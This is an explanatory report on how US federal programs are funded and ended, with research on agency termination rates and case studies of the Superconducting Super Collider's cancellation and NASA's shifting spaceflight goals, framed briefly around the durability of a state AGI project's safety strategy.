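# Program cancellations and strategic reversals when governments change

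## How US federal programs are funded, changed and ended

A government can cancel a public program before it achieves its goal, or keep the organization and change the goal. Both decisions affect large technology projects most, because these often need ten to thirty years of steady support, while voters can replace a government every few years. In 1993 the US Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after construction had begun. Successive US presidents have given NASA different destinations. But a program can keep the same course when the government changes. The US Navy's nuclear reactor program has kept its purpose and safety culture for decades.

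Governments may face the same problem with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A state AGI project, one that a government runs or directs, would need a safety strategy with rules for testing, securing, releasing and halting its systems, and the staff and money to carry them out. The officials who write that strategy may no longer be in office when the most capable systems arrive. How long the strategy lasts will depend partly on ordinary budget law and on who holds which powers. In the United States those powers are unusually divided. An administration, meaning the president and the officials the president appoints, can change every four years. Voters choose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate every two years. Career staff, whom agencies hire on merit, normally stay when the administration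 or Congress changes.

### From authorization to contract

A federal program normally rests on two kinds of law. An authorization creates the program or permits it to exist, and may set conditions or a ceiling on its funding. An appropriation lets an agency commit money. According to Saturno's (2023) *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*, a Congressional Research Service guide, the House wrote this separation into its rules in the 1830s to keep long policy debates from delaying funding. Congress has no duty to appropriate what it has authorized, so a ten-year authorization does not guarantee ten years of funding. Congress can also appropriate money for a program whose authorization has lapsed. The agency may generally spend that money, because the requirement for prior authorization is a rule of congressional procedure and does not limit the resulting law.

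Congress usually provides money one fiscal year at a time, from October 1 to September 30, through 12 regular appropriations bills that it often combines into larger ones. It can also make funds available for several years or until they are used up. Some spending, such as Social Security, continues without an annual decision, and in 2021 such spending made up about 70 percent of federal outlays. Most technology programs, however, need Congress to approve their funding each year. When Congress misses the October deadline, it can pass a continuing resolution, a temporary measure that typically keeps agencies near the previous year's rate of spending and bars them from starting new projects. An office with a steady payroll can operate within these limits, but a construction project whose costs should rise steeply in its third year may be delayed even though nobody voted to delay it.

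The president starts the annual budget process with a request to Congress. According to the National Science Foundation (NSF) guide *Federal Budgeting and Appropriations Process*, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) starts giving agencies guidance in July, makes the final decisions on their proposals, and has the request ready for Congress around the first Monday in February. The fiscal year it covers begins the following October. A president who takes office on January 20 therefore inherits a request that the previous administration has largely prepared. Congress may ignore the request, but it is the starting point for funding decisions, and a program left out of it needs legislators to defend it.

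Once an appropriation passes, OMB and the agency divide the money into installments, and the agency then obligates it by signing contracts, awarding grants and hiring people. The payments may follow years later. The Antideficiency Act, whose first version dates from 1870, bars agencies from committing money that Congress has not yet appropriated, unless another law allows it. So a company building a machine over fifteen years generally has a firm promise of payment only for the part Congress has already funded.

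A president can also start or redirect work by executive order, an instruction to the executive branch under powers the president already has. An order is quick, but it provides no new money, and a successor can withdraw it. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, point out that executive action alone can end an agency created by executive or departmental order. Ending an agency created by statute requires another statute, although between 1946 and 1983 a reorganization plan could also do it.

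### Where a program can stop

Congress has the most ways to end a program. It can repeal the authorization, leave the program out of an appropriation, forbid the use of funds for it, or rescind money it has already appropriated. Often it can end a program by doing nothing, because annual funds lapse on their own. In 1995 a new Republican majority denied the Bureau of Mines its appropriation, and within three months the bureau, which dated from the early twentieth century, had closed, eliminating more than 1,200 jobs (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, 2010).

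A president can omit a program from the budget request, veto a bill that funds it, withdraw an executive order, or ask Congress to cancel the money. None of these is likely to end a program established by statute if its supporters in Congress keep backing it. The veto is a particularly poor tool because it blocks the whole bill, including funding for everything else in it.

An agency head has less formal power but considerable room to change programs quietly. Appropriations accounts are broad, and the amounts intended for each project often appear only in committee reports. An agency can generally move money between activities within an account, which is called reprogramming, though it often has to notify the committees. Moving money between accounts requires statutory authority. An agency head unsympathetic to a project can therefore slow its contracts and let its staff leave without formally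 deciding to end it.

Impoundment is the executive's refusal or delay in spending money that Congress has appropriated. According to Saturno, the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 recognizes two forms. In a deferral, the president delays spending within the fiscal year. Since 1987 the law has allowed this only to provide for contingencies, to save money through greater efficiency, or where a statute specifically permits it, so disliking a program is not a valid reason to defer its funding. In a rescission, the president asks Congress to cancel the money and may withhold it for 45 days of session while Congress considers the request. If Congress passes no bill in that time, the agency must release the funds. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviews these requests, reports any impoundment that the president has not disclosed, and can sue to free the money, according to GAO's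 *Impoundment Control Act*. Under the Act, a president cannot end a funded program alone, but the Trump administration has contested that limit. Most recently, in September 2026, it announced a cancellation of almost $1 billion that some lawmakers in both parties called illegal, according to CBS News's *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress* (2026).

### Termination, restructuring and reversal

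Researchers differ in what they count as the end of a program or agency. Strictly, termination means that a program or agency ends and no successor carries on its work. Restructuring is a merger, split, transfer or change of mission after which some of the program continues. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) describes cases of both in a single department under the Republican majority of 1995. The Republicans eliminated the Bureau of Mines and most of its work. They also abolished the National Biological Service as a separate agency, but most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey, which had survived their attempt to close it. An agency's functions often continue after it is abolished. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Department of Transportation.

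A reversal is a change in a program's goal or existence that undoes an earlier government's decision. It may be a termination, a restructuring or a revival. A new government may also reverse only the goal and leave the agency, its staff and its budget in place, in which case the reversal doesn't appear in counts of terminated agencies and programs.

Many terminations have nothing to do with a change of party, so the end of a program after an election is weak evidence that the election caused it. Boin and colleagues traced 63 federal organizations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, 1933 to 1936, and found that only 16 still existed in 2007. A Democratic president and Congress had abolished 83 percent of those that ended. About half of the 63 were gone within 12 years, before any Republican president or Republican Congress could have ended them. Some were relief bodies for an economic emergency,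 and some had an expiry date from the start.

### How often agencies and programs end

Political scientists long held that government agencies hardly ever die, and that each year of survival makes the next more likely. They usually cite Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), though Kaufman concluded that agencies do die, but seldom. Boin and colleagues report his result as the loss of 15 percent of the agencies that existed in 1923 over the next fifty years. Lewis reports it as 27 deaths among 421 agencies, or 6 percent. The larger total probably includes agencies founded after 1923, since 27 deaths are 15 percent of only about 180 agencies. Either way, the sample leaned toward survivors, because Kaufman compared only 1923 and 1973 and so missed agencies that were created and died between those dates.

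Lewis set out to include those missing agencies. Using the appendix of abolished agencies in the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory, Lewis followed 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59 percent) had ended, although the paper gives the figure as 62 percent.

Lewis then estimated what affects the hazard rate, the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then. The rate was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president who held office at the agency's founding. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as it was under divided government. Lewis's data contain only 251 endings in roughly 6,500 agency-years, a little under 4 percent a year, so a president of the other party raises a typical agency's yearly risk from about 3 percent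 to about 5 percent.

Agencies that Congress created by statute had about half the hazard rate of agencies created by executive action. A statute is thus one form of insulation, meaning any legal, financial or organizational arrangement that makes a program harder for later governments to change. However, an agency whose founders could get a bill through Congress probably had wider support to begin with, and that support, rather than the statute, may explain the lower hazard rate.

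An agency's risk of termination also depends on its age. Carpenter and Lewis reanalyzed the same data, leaving out agencies that were meant to be temporary. They found that the risk starts low, peaks somewhere between the second and twelfth years, depending on the statistical model, and then declines. Their explanation is that politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare events such as scandals and failures, and wait for evidence to build up before taking a step that is expensive and hard to undo. By the same reasoning, they predicted fewer terminations when the deficit is large, because closing an agency costs money up front in severance, relocation and deals with its defenders. The data supported this too, though less firmly once they controlled for the number of new agencies. For a project to build a large machine, the years of greatest risk tend to come under the second administration,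 often well before the machine works.

A technology project is more like a program than an agency, which usually houses many programs. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, studied 2,059 domestic programs from 1971 to 2003. In its first decade, a program had a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of being restructured or terminated, and about a 1 percent chance of being terminated. Lewis's yearly rate is much closer to the 4 to 5 percent figure, probably because Lewis counts an agency as terminated once its name, location and functions have all changed, even if its staff and part of its work continue. The 2010 study excluded defense programs, so its rates do not apply directly to missile defense or naval reactors.

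Small yearly risks become large ones over the life of a long project. Take 4.5 percent, the middle of the range. A program has a 95.5 percent chance of getting through any single year intact, and its chance of getting through ten such years is 0.955 raised to the tenth power:

1 − 0.955¹⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.63 = 0.37

The chance of restructuring or termination within the decade is about 37 percent. Adding the ten yearly rates would give 45 percent, which is too high because each year's rate applies only to programs that have not yet been restructured or terminated. For termination alone, at 1 percent a year, the ten-year chance is a little under 10 percent. A new program is therefore much more likely to be merged, moved or given another mission than to be terminated.

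### A new president or a new Congress

In the United States, unlike in many parliamentary systems, the presidency and the legislative majority can change hands separately, and researchers disagree about which change matters more to a program's survival. Berry, Burden and Howell found that changes in Congress matter more. When the party that held the majority at a program's enactment loses 10 percent of its seats, the chance of termination roughly doubles. A change in the president's party has no clear effect once the analysis accounts for Congress. A presidential effect did appear when they dropped the congressional measures, which would be expected if new presidents tend to arrive with new legislators and the analysis then attributes the legislators' effect to the president.

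The same thing may partly explain the presidential effect in Lewis. Lewis's main analysis records only whether the House has a different majority party than it had at the agency's founding. Democrats held the House continuously from 1955 to the start of 1995, so that measure barely changed, while the size of the majority varied widely and the presidency changed parties five times. A presidential variable can therefore pick up the effects of shifts in Congress that the House variable misses. But the contrast remained when Lewis used ideology scores for each president and for the median member of the House, which do shift from one Congress to the next. A large ideological change in the White House raised the hazard rate by 46 percent, while the effect of change in the House was only about 4 percent.

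A likelier reason is that presidents have more power over agencies than over programs. In Carpenter and Lewis's data, roughly two-fifths of the agency-years belong to agencies created by executive or departmental order, which executive action can close. For most of the period, presidents could also use reorganization plans. By contrast, a congressional majority enacted the programs in Berry, Burden and Howell's study, and ending them generally takes a congressional decision on law or funding. Lewis's agencies also include some in defense and foreign affairs, where presidents tend to have more discretion.

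A more recent study, *What drives program terminations for the federal government?* (Kasdin and McCann, 2022), combined a survey of budget officials and congressional staff with OMB's budget data. It found that both the president's budget request and changes in party control of Congress affected terminations. Scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, a federal system for grading programs, did not seem to make a difference.

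A large civilian technology program usually needs annual appropriations that grow for years before it produces results. It is therefore more like the programs in Berry, Burden and Howell's study than an office that a president can close by order, so its survival should depend mainly on Congress. A new president is more likely to influence the program's goal, its pace and who runs it.

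## The Superconducting Super Collider, 1983 to 1993

Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider in October 1993, although President Clinton, a Democrat, supported it, as had his two Republican predecessors. The accelerator was to fill a ring-shaped tunnel 54 miles around, south of Dallas. Superconducting magnets would steer two beams of protons in opposite directions until they collided with an energy of 40 trillion electron volts (TeV), more than 20 times the energy of the best US machine then operating, the Tevatron at Fermilab in Illinois. Physicists wanted that energy chiefly to find the Higgs boson, a particle that theory predicted but nobody had observed. In *Statement of the Honorable John H. Gibbons* (1993), Clinton's science adviser told the Senate that the collider would also let physicists examine why particles have the masses they do.

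### From proposal to construction

The project began with the cancellation of a smaller collider, Isabelle. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was building Isabelle in the early 1980s but was having trouble with its magnets, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had beaten the Americans to two important particles. According to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994), Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, told the Energy Department's physics advisers that he would support a machine costing about ten times as much if they recommended cancelling Isabelle. They accepted in 1983, and Reagan approved the new collider in January 1987.

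The department then invited states to compete for the site and received 43 proposals. Mervis's *Big Collisions Are In Store For The SSC* reported that it announced its choice, Texas, two days after the 1988 election. George H. W. Bush, who won that election, was an adopted Texan. Several politicians from the losing states turned against the project. Construction started in 1991, and boring of the main tunnel started in January 1993. By that autumn crews had dug 77,065 feet, about 14.6 miles, according to an official chronology in RootsWeb's *Superconducting Super Collider (SSC)*.

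The collider's estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion when Reagan approved the project to $5.9 billion two years later, $8.25 billion in January 1991 and more than $11 billion by mid-1993. These figures overstate the growth somewhat because, as GAO's *Super Collider Estimates and Germany's Industrially Produced Magnets* (1991) explains, the early estimates covered different costs and periods. The Department of Energy gave Congress a more comparable figure of $5.3 billion in 1987, which included inflation up to the year of spending. Measured from that figure, the estimate roughly doubled in six years.

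Much of the cost increase before 1991 came from design changes. Engineers widened the opening in the main magnets from 40 to 50 millimeters and doubled the energy at which protons would enter the main ring, because the original design might not have worked reliably. Riordan (2016), in *A bridge too far*, puts the cost of reducing such risks at roughly $2 billion. Wolfgang Panofsky, a senior accelerator physicist, proposed lowering the collision energy to 35 TeV to recover some of the money, but an advisory panel unanimously kept it at 40 TeV.

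### How the House turned

In 1989 the House voted 331 to 92 to go ahead with building the collider. An attempt to cancel it in 1991 failed by 251 to 165, according to *October 1993*, a history by the American Physical Society. Then in June 1992 the House voted 232 to 181 to end it. The recession and the approaching election, in which the deficit became a leading issue, are more likely causes of the reversal than new members or a higher cost estimate. No general election separated the last two votes, so almost the same members cast them, and the official estimate had stayed at $8.25 billion. The vote also contradicted *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992), a report published two months earlier by GAO, Congress's auditor, which expected continued funding to become more likely as the investment grew.

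The Senate rescued the project that year. House and Senate negotiators put $517 million for it into the final bill despite the House vote, and Bush signed the bill in October. This outraged the House opponents, who spent 1993 trying to prevent a repeat, according to *SSC Critics Continue Opposition* (1993) from the American Institute of Physics (AIP). On June 24, 1993, the House voted 280 to 150 to end the collider. On September 30, the Senate voted 57 to 42 to set aside a motion to end it, as Voteview's *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 296* records, and the negotiators again restored full funding.

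According to AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993), the collider's supporters tried and failed on October 19 to send the bill back to the negotiators without a direct vote on the project. The House then voted 282 to 143 to instruct its negotiators to terminate it. The Senate gave way and passed the revised bill 89 to 11, as the Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton* reported.

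Party affiliation had little to do with the result. AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993) lists 85 Democrats and 58 Republicans who supported the collider in October, about a third of the voting members of each party. Democrats held the House majority throughout the project.

### The new president

Clinton asked Congress to continue the project. In his *Letter to Representative William H. Natcher on the Superconducting Super Collider* (1993), he told the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee that abandoning it would signal a retreat from US leadership in basic science. Vice President Gore, who had voted against the collider as a senator, telephoned Texas Democrats the next day to support it. When Clinton signed the appropriations bill on October 28, he called the termination "a serious loss" for high-energy physics in his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development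 Appropriations Act, 1994*.

It is less clear how hard Clinton tried to save the collider. Physics Today reported that neither he nor his energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, telephoned opponents or undecided members during the floor debates. By contrast, Physics Today (1992) had counted Bush among those who lobbied to save the big science projects. But Bush's support had not prevented the first House defeat, and in October 1993 supporters would have needed 70 members to change sides. Phone calls from the White House probably could not have persuaded that many.

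Clinton's budget probably did more harm. To reduce annual spending, the administration proposed finishing the collider three years later, which raised its total cost. According to Rezendes (1993), in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, which is GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, the delay would add at least $1.6 billion. Another $1.2 billion came from items that the Energy Department had always left out, such as part of the cost of the particle detectors. Adding both to the 1991 estimate gives the figure that opponents quoted:

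8.25 + 1.2 + 1.6 ≈ 11 billion dollars

So a president who supported the project caused more than half of the last increase. Rezendes also warned that if annual funding stayed near the level planned for 1995 to 1997, the collider might never be finished, because overhead and inflation would use up the money.

### Cost, management and foreign money

Cost growth alone does not usually end a physics project, although the collider's opponents talked about cost more than anything else. Thomas Kirk, the collider laboratory's deputy director during the shutdown, made this point at a later panel, which Raddick covered for the American Physical Society. Kirk said that other large machines had doubled in price and still been funded, and that the $11 billion figure "was not what killed the SSC." The timing supports him, since the House voted against the project in 1992, before that figure existed.

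The project was poorly managed. Universities Research Association, the nonprofit group of universities that held the main contract, gave low priority to the system for tracking costs and schedule, which did not produce its first monthly report until December 1992. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) found that the main construction subcontractor was 51 percent over its planned cost and 19 percent behind schedule. The Department of Energy replied that such early trends were unreliable. Physicists, engineers from the defense industry and government overseers also fought over who was in charge. The change of administration from Reagan to Bush had contributed to this conflict. The new energy secretary, James Watkins, was a retired admiral who distrusted academics as managers, and he installed his own choice of project manager over the contractor's objections.

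The most damaging evidence came too late to explain the outcome. GAO published its report eight months after the House first voted to end the collider. Rezendes testified at the subcommittee hearing six days after the June 1993 vote, and the number of members voting for termination rose by only two between June and October. The findings probably made it harder to win votes back.

The shortage of foreign money was a longer-standing problem. The department's budget relied on $1.7 billion from other countries, but by December 1992 it had received about $15 million. Reagan had presented the collider as a way to restore American leadership, which gave other governments little reason to pay for it. The department had also ruled out a proposed site across the New York–Canada border because it judged that Canada's offer of cheap electricity would be unfair to the other bidders. By the time officials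 seriously sought partners, Europe had committed to CERN, and Japan doubted that Congress would keep supporting the project. O'Leary and Representative George Brown described a spiral in which missing contributions weakened support in Congress, which then discouraged contributors.

In March 1993 O'Leary circulated a draft letter in which Clinton would ask Japan's prime minister for $1 billion for the collider. Riordan describes memos, made public in 2014, in which Gibbons and other aides advised against sending it. The National Security Council feared that Japan would think the collider mattered more to Washington than Japanese aid to Russia. Clinton never sent the letter, and neither Reagan nor Bush had asked Japan directly either.

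### The Cold War, the deficit and the new members

Several accounts attribute the collider's cancellation partly to the end of the Cold War. *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (2011) argues that it removed the motive of national prestige behind large scientific projects, and Riordan (2000), in *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider*, connects it with pressure to cut deficits and change the priorities of science policy. But it cannot have been enough by itself. The House kept the collider by 86 votes in 1991, more than a year after the Berlin Wall fell, and the rival that worried American physicists was in Switzerland, not the Soviet Union. The end of the Soviet threat probably took away an argument that had protected expensive physics from budget cutters.

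The deficit fits the timing better. It was around $300 billion a year, and members of both parties cited it in the June 1993 debate. Steven Weinberg, a physicist who lobbied dozens of legislators, said that many of them "needed a symbolic act of budget cutting." "Symbolic" is a fair description, since the $640 million requested for 1994 was about 0.2 percent of the deficit. Congress spent the whole sum on shutting the project down, so the vote saved nothing that year. The savings would come later, from the billions that Congress no longer had to provide.

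Many newspapers and physicists blamed the collider's cancellation on House members first elected in 1992. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) counted 81 of the 113 voting freshmen against the collider, or 72 percent. Without the freshmen, the House would still have voted to end it by roughly 200 to 115. Their votes widened the margin, which may have mattered to the Senate. It had overridden the House in 1992, when the margin was 51 votes, but conceded in October 1993, when it was 139.

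### Why the space station survived

On June 23, 1993, the House voted to keep NASA's space station by a single vote, and the next day it voted against the collider. The station was also expensive, over budget and a product of the Reagan years. AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) also gives the previous year's votes, which show that both projects were losing support. The station's margin fell from 56 votes to one, while the margin against the collider grew from 51 to 130. The two 1993 votes are not exactly alike, since one concerned an authorization and the other an appropriation, but the station seems to have survived mainly because it started with more support.

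Jobs probably explain much of that support. The collider laboratory said it had placed about 20,000 orders in 46 states, but most were small. A spokesman told AIP that the collider was big enough to be visible but, unlike the station, did not provide enough jobs across the country to outweigh the case for ending it. The station also already had foreign partners, including Japan, so cancelling it would have broken commitments to other governments.

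In *Accelerators Beyond The Tevatron?* (2010), a Fermilab physicist recalls a 1993 agreement to build the space station with Russia as one reason Congress ended the collider. The agreement may have strengthened the station's position, but the House had first voted against the collider in 1992.

### Too large to manage, or too easy to cut

Riordan, a physicist and historian, came to believe that the collider was too large for American particle physicists to manage and defend. The Texas site had no laboratory, and many of the senior people who had designed the machine went back to their universities instead of moving there. The project therefore had to hire engineers from the shrinking defense industry, whose ways of working the physicists disliked. Riordan and two coauthors estimate that building in Texas instead of beside Fermilab added about $2 billion to the cost. Riordan thinks a collider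 with half the energy, or a billion-dollar extension of Fermilab, would probably have survived.

A smaller American project, a superconducting accelerator built in Virginia during the same years, gives this some support. It successfully used parts of the same management model, with a clear chain of command and careful attention to political backing. Its construction manager wrote *Tunnel Visions*, Physics Today's review of the three historians' book.

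The comparison with CERN is harder to interpret because its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) had an experienced team, an existing tunnel and a single project leader, yet its cost still rose by about half, from 2.8 billion to more than 4.3 billion Swiss francs. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb also credit CERN's governing council, in which member states settled such problems largely by consensus. The LHC never faced an annual vote on its survival. The same protection might have given the Texas project time to correct its management, which was improving by 1992, but without it even a well-run collider would have had to get through the budget fights of 1992 and 1993.

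The collider's size was partly a political decision. Riordan argues that 20 TeV would have been too close to what CERN could reach, and that opponents would have asked why the United States did not join the Europeans instead. A cheaper collider would have been easier to manage but harder to justify as a restoration of American leadership. Poor management and weak foreign support left the project vulnerable, and deficit politics then turned a House majority against it in 1992, before the change of president.

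### What was lost and where the physics went

The federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas another $409 million, and more than 80 percent of the work remained. Over 2,000 people worked at the laboratory, including more than 250 foreign scientists and engineers. Dismissed employees could receive up to 90 days' pay under the terms in AIP's *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC* (1993). Texas demanded a refund of $539 million. To clear the site, the government had bought 16,000 acres and nearly 200 homes, and the community of Boz, where about 400 people lived, had disappeared (Los Angeles Times, 1993). A chemical manufacturer bought the laboratory site in 2012.

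Scientists in other fields who hoped for the collider's money did not get it. The damage to particle physics lasted. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) quotes a physicist who said, a decade later, that graduate students were "staying away in droves."

Much of the research moved to Europe. In 1994 the Energy Department's advisory panel recommended that the United States take a significant part in the LHC, and in 1997 the department recommended contributing more than $531 million, according to *How hadron collider experiments contributed to the development of QCD* (2018). When physicists at CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012, the LHC was running at about half its 14 TeV design energy and about a fifth of the energy planned for the Texas machine.

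## NASA's human spaceflight goals from Apollo to Artemis

Presidents have repeatedly changed the destination of US human spaceflight, from the Moon to Earth orbit, back to the Moon, to an asteroid and then to the Moon again. No Congress has tried to end human spaceflight altogether, though NASA's space station narrowly survived the budget fights of 1993.

| Announced | President | Goal | What followed |
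|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Kennedy | Land on the Moon by 1970 | Six landings, 1969 to 1972 |
| 1972 | Nixon | A reusable shuttle to Earth orbit | Flights from 1981 to 2011 |
| 1984 | Reagan | A permanent space station within a decade | Crews aboard since 2000 |
| 1989 | George H. W. Bush | The Moon, then Mars | Congress refused most of the money |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | The Moon by 2020, later Mars | Obama proposed cancelling it in 2010 |
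| 2010 | Obama | An asteroid by 2025, later Mars | Trump dropped the asteroid in 2017 |
| 2017 | Trump | The Moon, later Mars | Biden kept it; NASA plans a landing in 2028 |

### From Apollo to the shuttle

Cuts to the Moon program began before Nixon took office. NASA's budget peaked in the mid-1960s at more than 4 percent of federal spending and then fell under Johnson. In 1968 NASA decided not to build more than the 15 Saturn V rockets it had ordered, which limited how many landings any later president could approve. After the first landing in July 1969, a group led by Vice President Spiro Agnew proposed a space station, a Moon base and an expedition to Mars. Nixon declined to fund the plan. In 1970 NASA cancelled three planned landings, and the last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972.

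Nixon approved the space shuttle in January 1972, considering, among other things, aerospace jobs in an election year. NASA had wanted the shuttle mainly to serve a space station, but Nixon did not approve the station, so for years NASA had a vehicle without its planned destination. Nixon made the change of goal explicit, but Johnson and Congress had made the budget cuts that led to it before he took office.

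On July 20, 1989, the twentieth anniversary of the first Moon landing, George H. W. Bush proposed the Space Exploration Initiative, which would send astronauts back to the Moon to stay and then to Mars. Cost estimates reached about $500 billion over two or three decades. The Democratic Congress refused nearly all the money Bush requested to begin it, so here too the goal had failed before the presidency changed hands. The Clinton administration dropped what was left. The initiative had no large contracts or half-built vehicles, so few members of Congress had jobs at home to defend.

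### Constellation and its budget

George W. Bush set the next Moon goal in January 2004, a year after the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. His Vision for Space Exploration called for a landing by 2020 and eventual trips to Mars. Under the resulting NASA program, Constellation, the Ares I rocket would launch crews into Earth orbit in the Orion capsule. The much larger Ares V would launch the Altair lander, which would dock with Orion before the trip to the Moon. To free money for this, NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010 and leave the space station at the end of 2015.

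Congress endorsed the plan in two authorization acts, in 2005 under a Republican majority and in 2008 under a Democratic one. However, according to the Congressional Research Service's January 2011 report *The Future of NASA*, Bush's original plan added a total of only $1 billion to NASA's budget over five years. Later Bush budgets more than eliminated that increase, and Congress appropriated even less, so most of the plan's funding had to come from NASA's other activities.

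Meanwhile, cost estimates rose. In 2004 NASA put the cost of developing human exploration systems, up to the first landing, at $64 billion. A year later it estimated $104 billion for the return to the Moon. GAO's 2007 figure for the whole Vision was $230 billion over two decades, but it covers more than the two earlier estimates. The first crewed flight of Ares I and Orion slipped from 2012 to 2015, and outside experts thought 2017 more likely. By then NASA would have left the space station, the first place Ares I and Orion were meant to take astronauts.

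GAO completed an audit of Constellation in August 2009, seven months after Obama took office. *NASA* (2009) recommended that the program develop a sound business case before moving from design into full development. The business case required firm requirements, mature technologies, a preliminary design, a realistic cost estimate, and enough money and time. The report also recommended that NASA delay a major design review, if necessary, until the business case was ready. Some of this is standard advice for a big engineering project, but NASA had already committed a great deal of money. *NASA* (Chaplain and Poling, 2010), GAO's testimony to the Senate, reported that the agency had spent more than $9 billion on Ares and Orion without setting the formal baselines that would have required it to report their costs and schedules publicly.

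The White House had commissioned its own review in May 2009. Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin who had served on similar panels under both parties, led the committee. In October it reported that under the existing budget neither Constellation nor any alternative would take astronauts to the Moon until "well into the 2030s, if ever." The committee judged that about $3 billion more a year would make a serious program possible. With that money, Constellation could reach the Moon in the mid-2020s, or NASA could follow a "flexible path" of visiting lunar orbit, asteroids and the moons of Mars before attempting a landing on Mars.

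Delgado (2010) points out in *Augustine Committee Report* that the committee did not tell Obama to cancel Constellation. Its charter allowed it to set out options but not to recommend one.

### The cancellation and the compromise

The decision involved very few people. *Space in transition* (Davis, 2016) describes meetings in the winter of 2009–10 among Obama, his science adviser, the budget office and the new NASA administrator, Charles Bolden. Doug Cooke, the senior career official in charge of exploration, learned of the plan from a newspaper five days before its release. The White House expected opposition from NASA centers, contractors and their representatives in Congress, so it kept the plan from them. The secrecy also left the people who ran the program day to day unable to defend the change.

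On February 1, 2010, Obama's budget request proposed no further money for Constellation. NASA would pay private companies to carry astronauts to the space station, keep the station running until at least 2020, and develop technology for later exploration. The request set no destination or date for sending astronauts beyond Earth orbit. After complaints from Congress, Obama set a goal of sending astronauts to an asteroid by 2025 in a speech at Kennedy Space Center on April 15. He also brought back Orion in a smaller role, as an escape craft for the station.

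But Congress had already made it unlawful to cancel Constellation without further legislation. In December 2009, while waiting for Obama's response to the Augustine report, it had barred NASA from using its appropriation for the "termination or elimination of any program, project or activity" of Constellation, or to start a replacement, until a later appropriations act allowed it. The accompanying report called major changes premature until the administration had made a proposal and Congress had considered it.

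In 2010, members of the House asked whether NASA was breaking the law against terminating Constellation. GAO's lawyers concluded that it was not, because NASA was still committing money to all five parts of the program listed in the budget, and changing priorities among them did not count as termination. Chaplain and Poling explained that NASA had discretion over how it ran Constellation as long as it did not end any of those parts. A law against termination can therefore keep a program formally in place while the agency slows the work.

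Democrats controlled both houses of Congress, but most members of the relevant committees opposed the president's plan. Above all, they doubted that private companies were ready to carry astronauts. *NASA's Project Constellation and the Future of Human Spaceflight* (Smith, 2011) says the plan's only vocal supporter on those committees was Dana Rohrabacher, a conservative Republican. In October 2010 Congress passed an authorization act under which NASA would buy commercial flights to the station, as Obama wanted. NASA would also build a large government rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), and a crew capsule for trips beyond Earth orbit, drawing on work already done for Constellation and the shuttle. NASA chose to keep Orion as the capsule.

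The NASA Authorization Act of 2010 directed NASA to build a new rocket, but it provided no money and left in place an earlier appropriation's ban on ending Constellation. Congress had not passed a regular budget for 2011, and the temporary measures that funded NASA extended the ban for six months. NASA's inspector general warned that, as a result, the agency could spend $575 million on unneeded work by the end of the fiscal year. Constellation formally ended on April 15, 2011, when Obama signed an appropriation without the ban.

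### Underfunding or politics

Constellation would almost certainly have missed its 2020 date under any president. In April 2009, the Congressional Budget Office calculated that NASA needed another $2 billion a year to stay on schedule, and the Augustine committee's figure was higher. Bush and Congress created most of that gap during his presidency by approving the goal without fully funding it.

A late program does not have to be cancelled, though. The CBO thought NASA could return to the Moon about three years late within its planned budget. The Augustine committee was far more pessimistic, perhaps partly because it tested the program against Obama's first budget plan and because the CBO left out probable cost growth in NASA's other work. But the committee also described a version of Constellation that could work with more money. In his April speech, Obama promised NASA an extra $6 billion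 over five years, or $1.2 billion a year. This was less than half of what the committee said exploration needed, and he intended it for other purposes.

The new administration brought the preference for those other purposes. Lori Garver, who led Obama's NASA transition team and became Bolden's deputy, favored technology research and commercial spaceflight. The team had been advised to examine Constellation before Obama adopted it as his own. Lack of money made the 2020 goal unattainable and a delay likely, but the change of president led to cancellation. A president more attached to the Moon might have delayed the landing, dropped Ares I, or done both.

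Party explains less, since a Democratic Congress blocked Obama's attempted cancellation for more than a year, even though terminations were more common under unified party control in Lewis's data. Many members had contractors or NASA centers in their states or districts, and the compromise protected much of that work but did much less for the human spaceflight goal. In January 2011, NASA told Congress that none of the rocket and capsule designs it had examined would fit the new law's budget and schedule.

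### An asteroid, then the Moon again

The asteroid goal never gained much support in Congress. In 2013 NASA changed the plan so that a robotic spacecraft would bring a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts in Orion could visit it. NASA later decided to bring back a boulder from an asteroid instead. Trump cancelled the mission in his first budget proposal in 2017, and that December he directed NASA to return astronauts to the Moon. Congress had funded SLS and Orion throughout, so the new destination did not require a new rocket or capsule.

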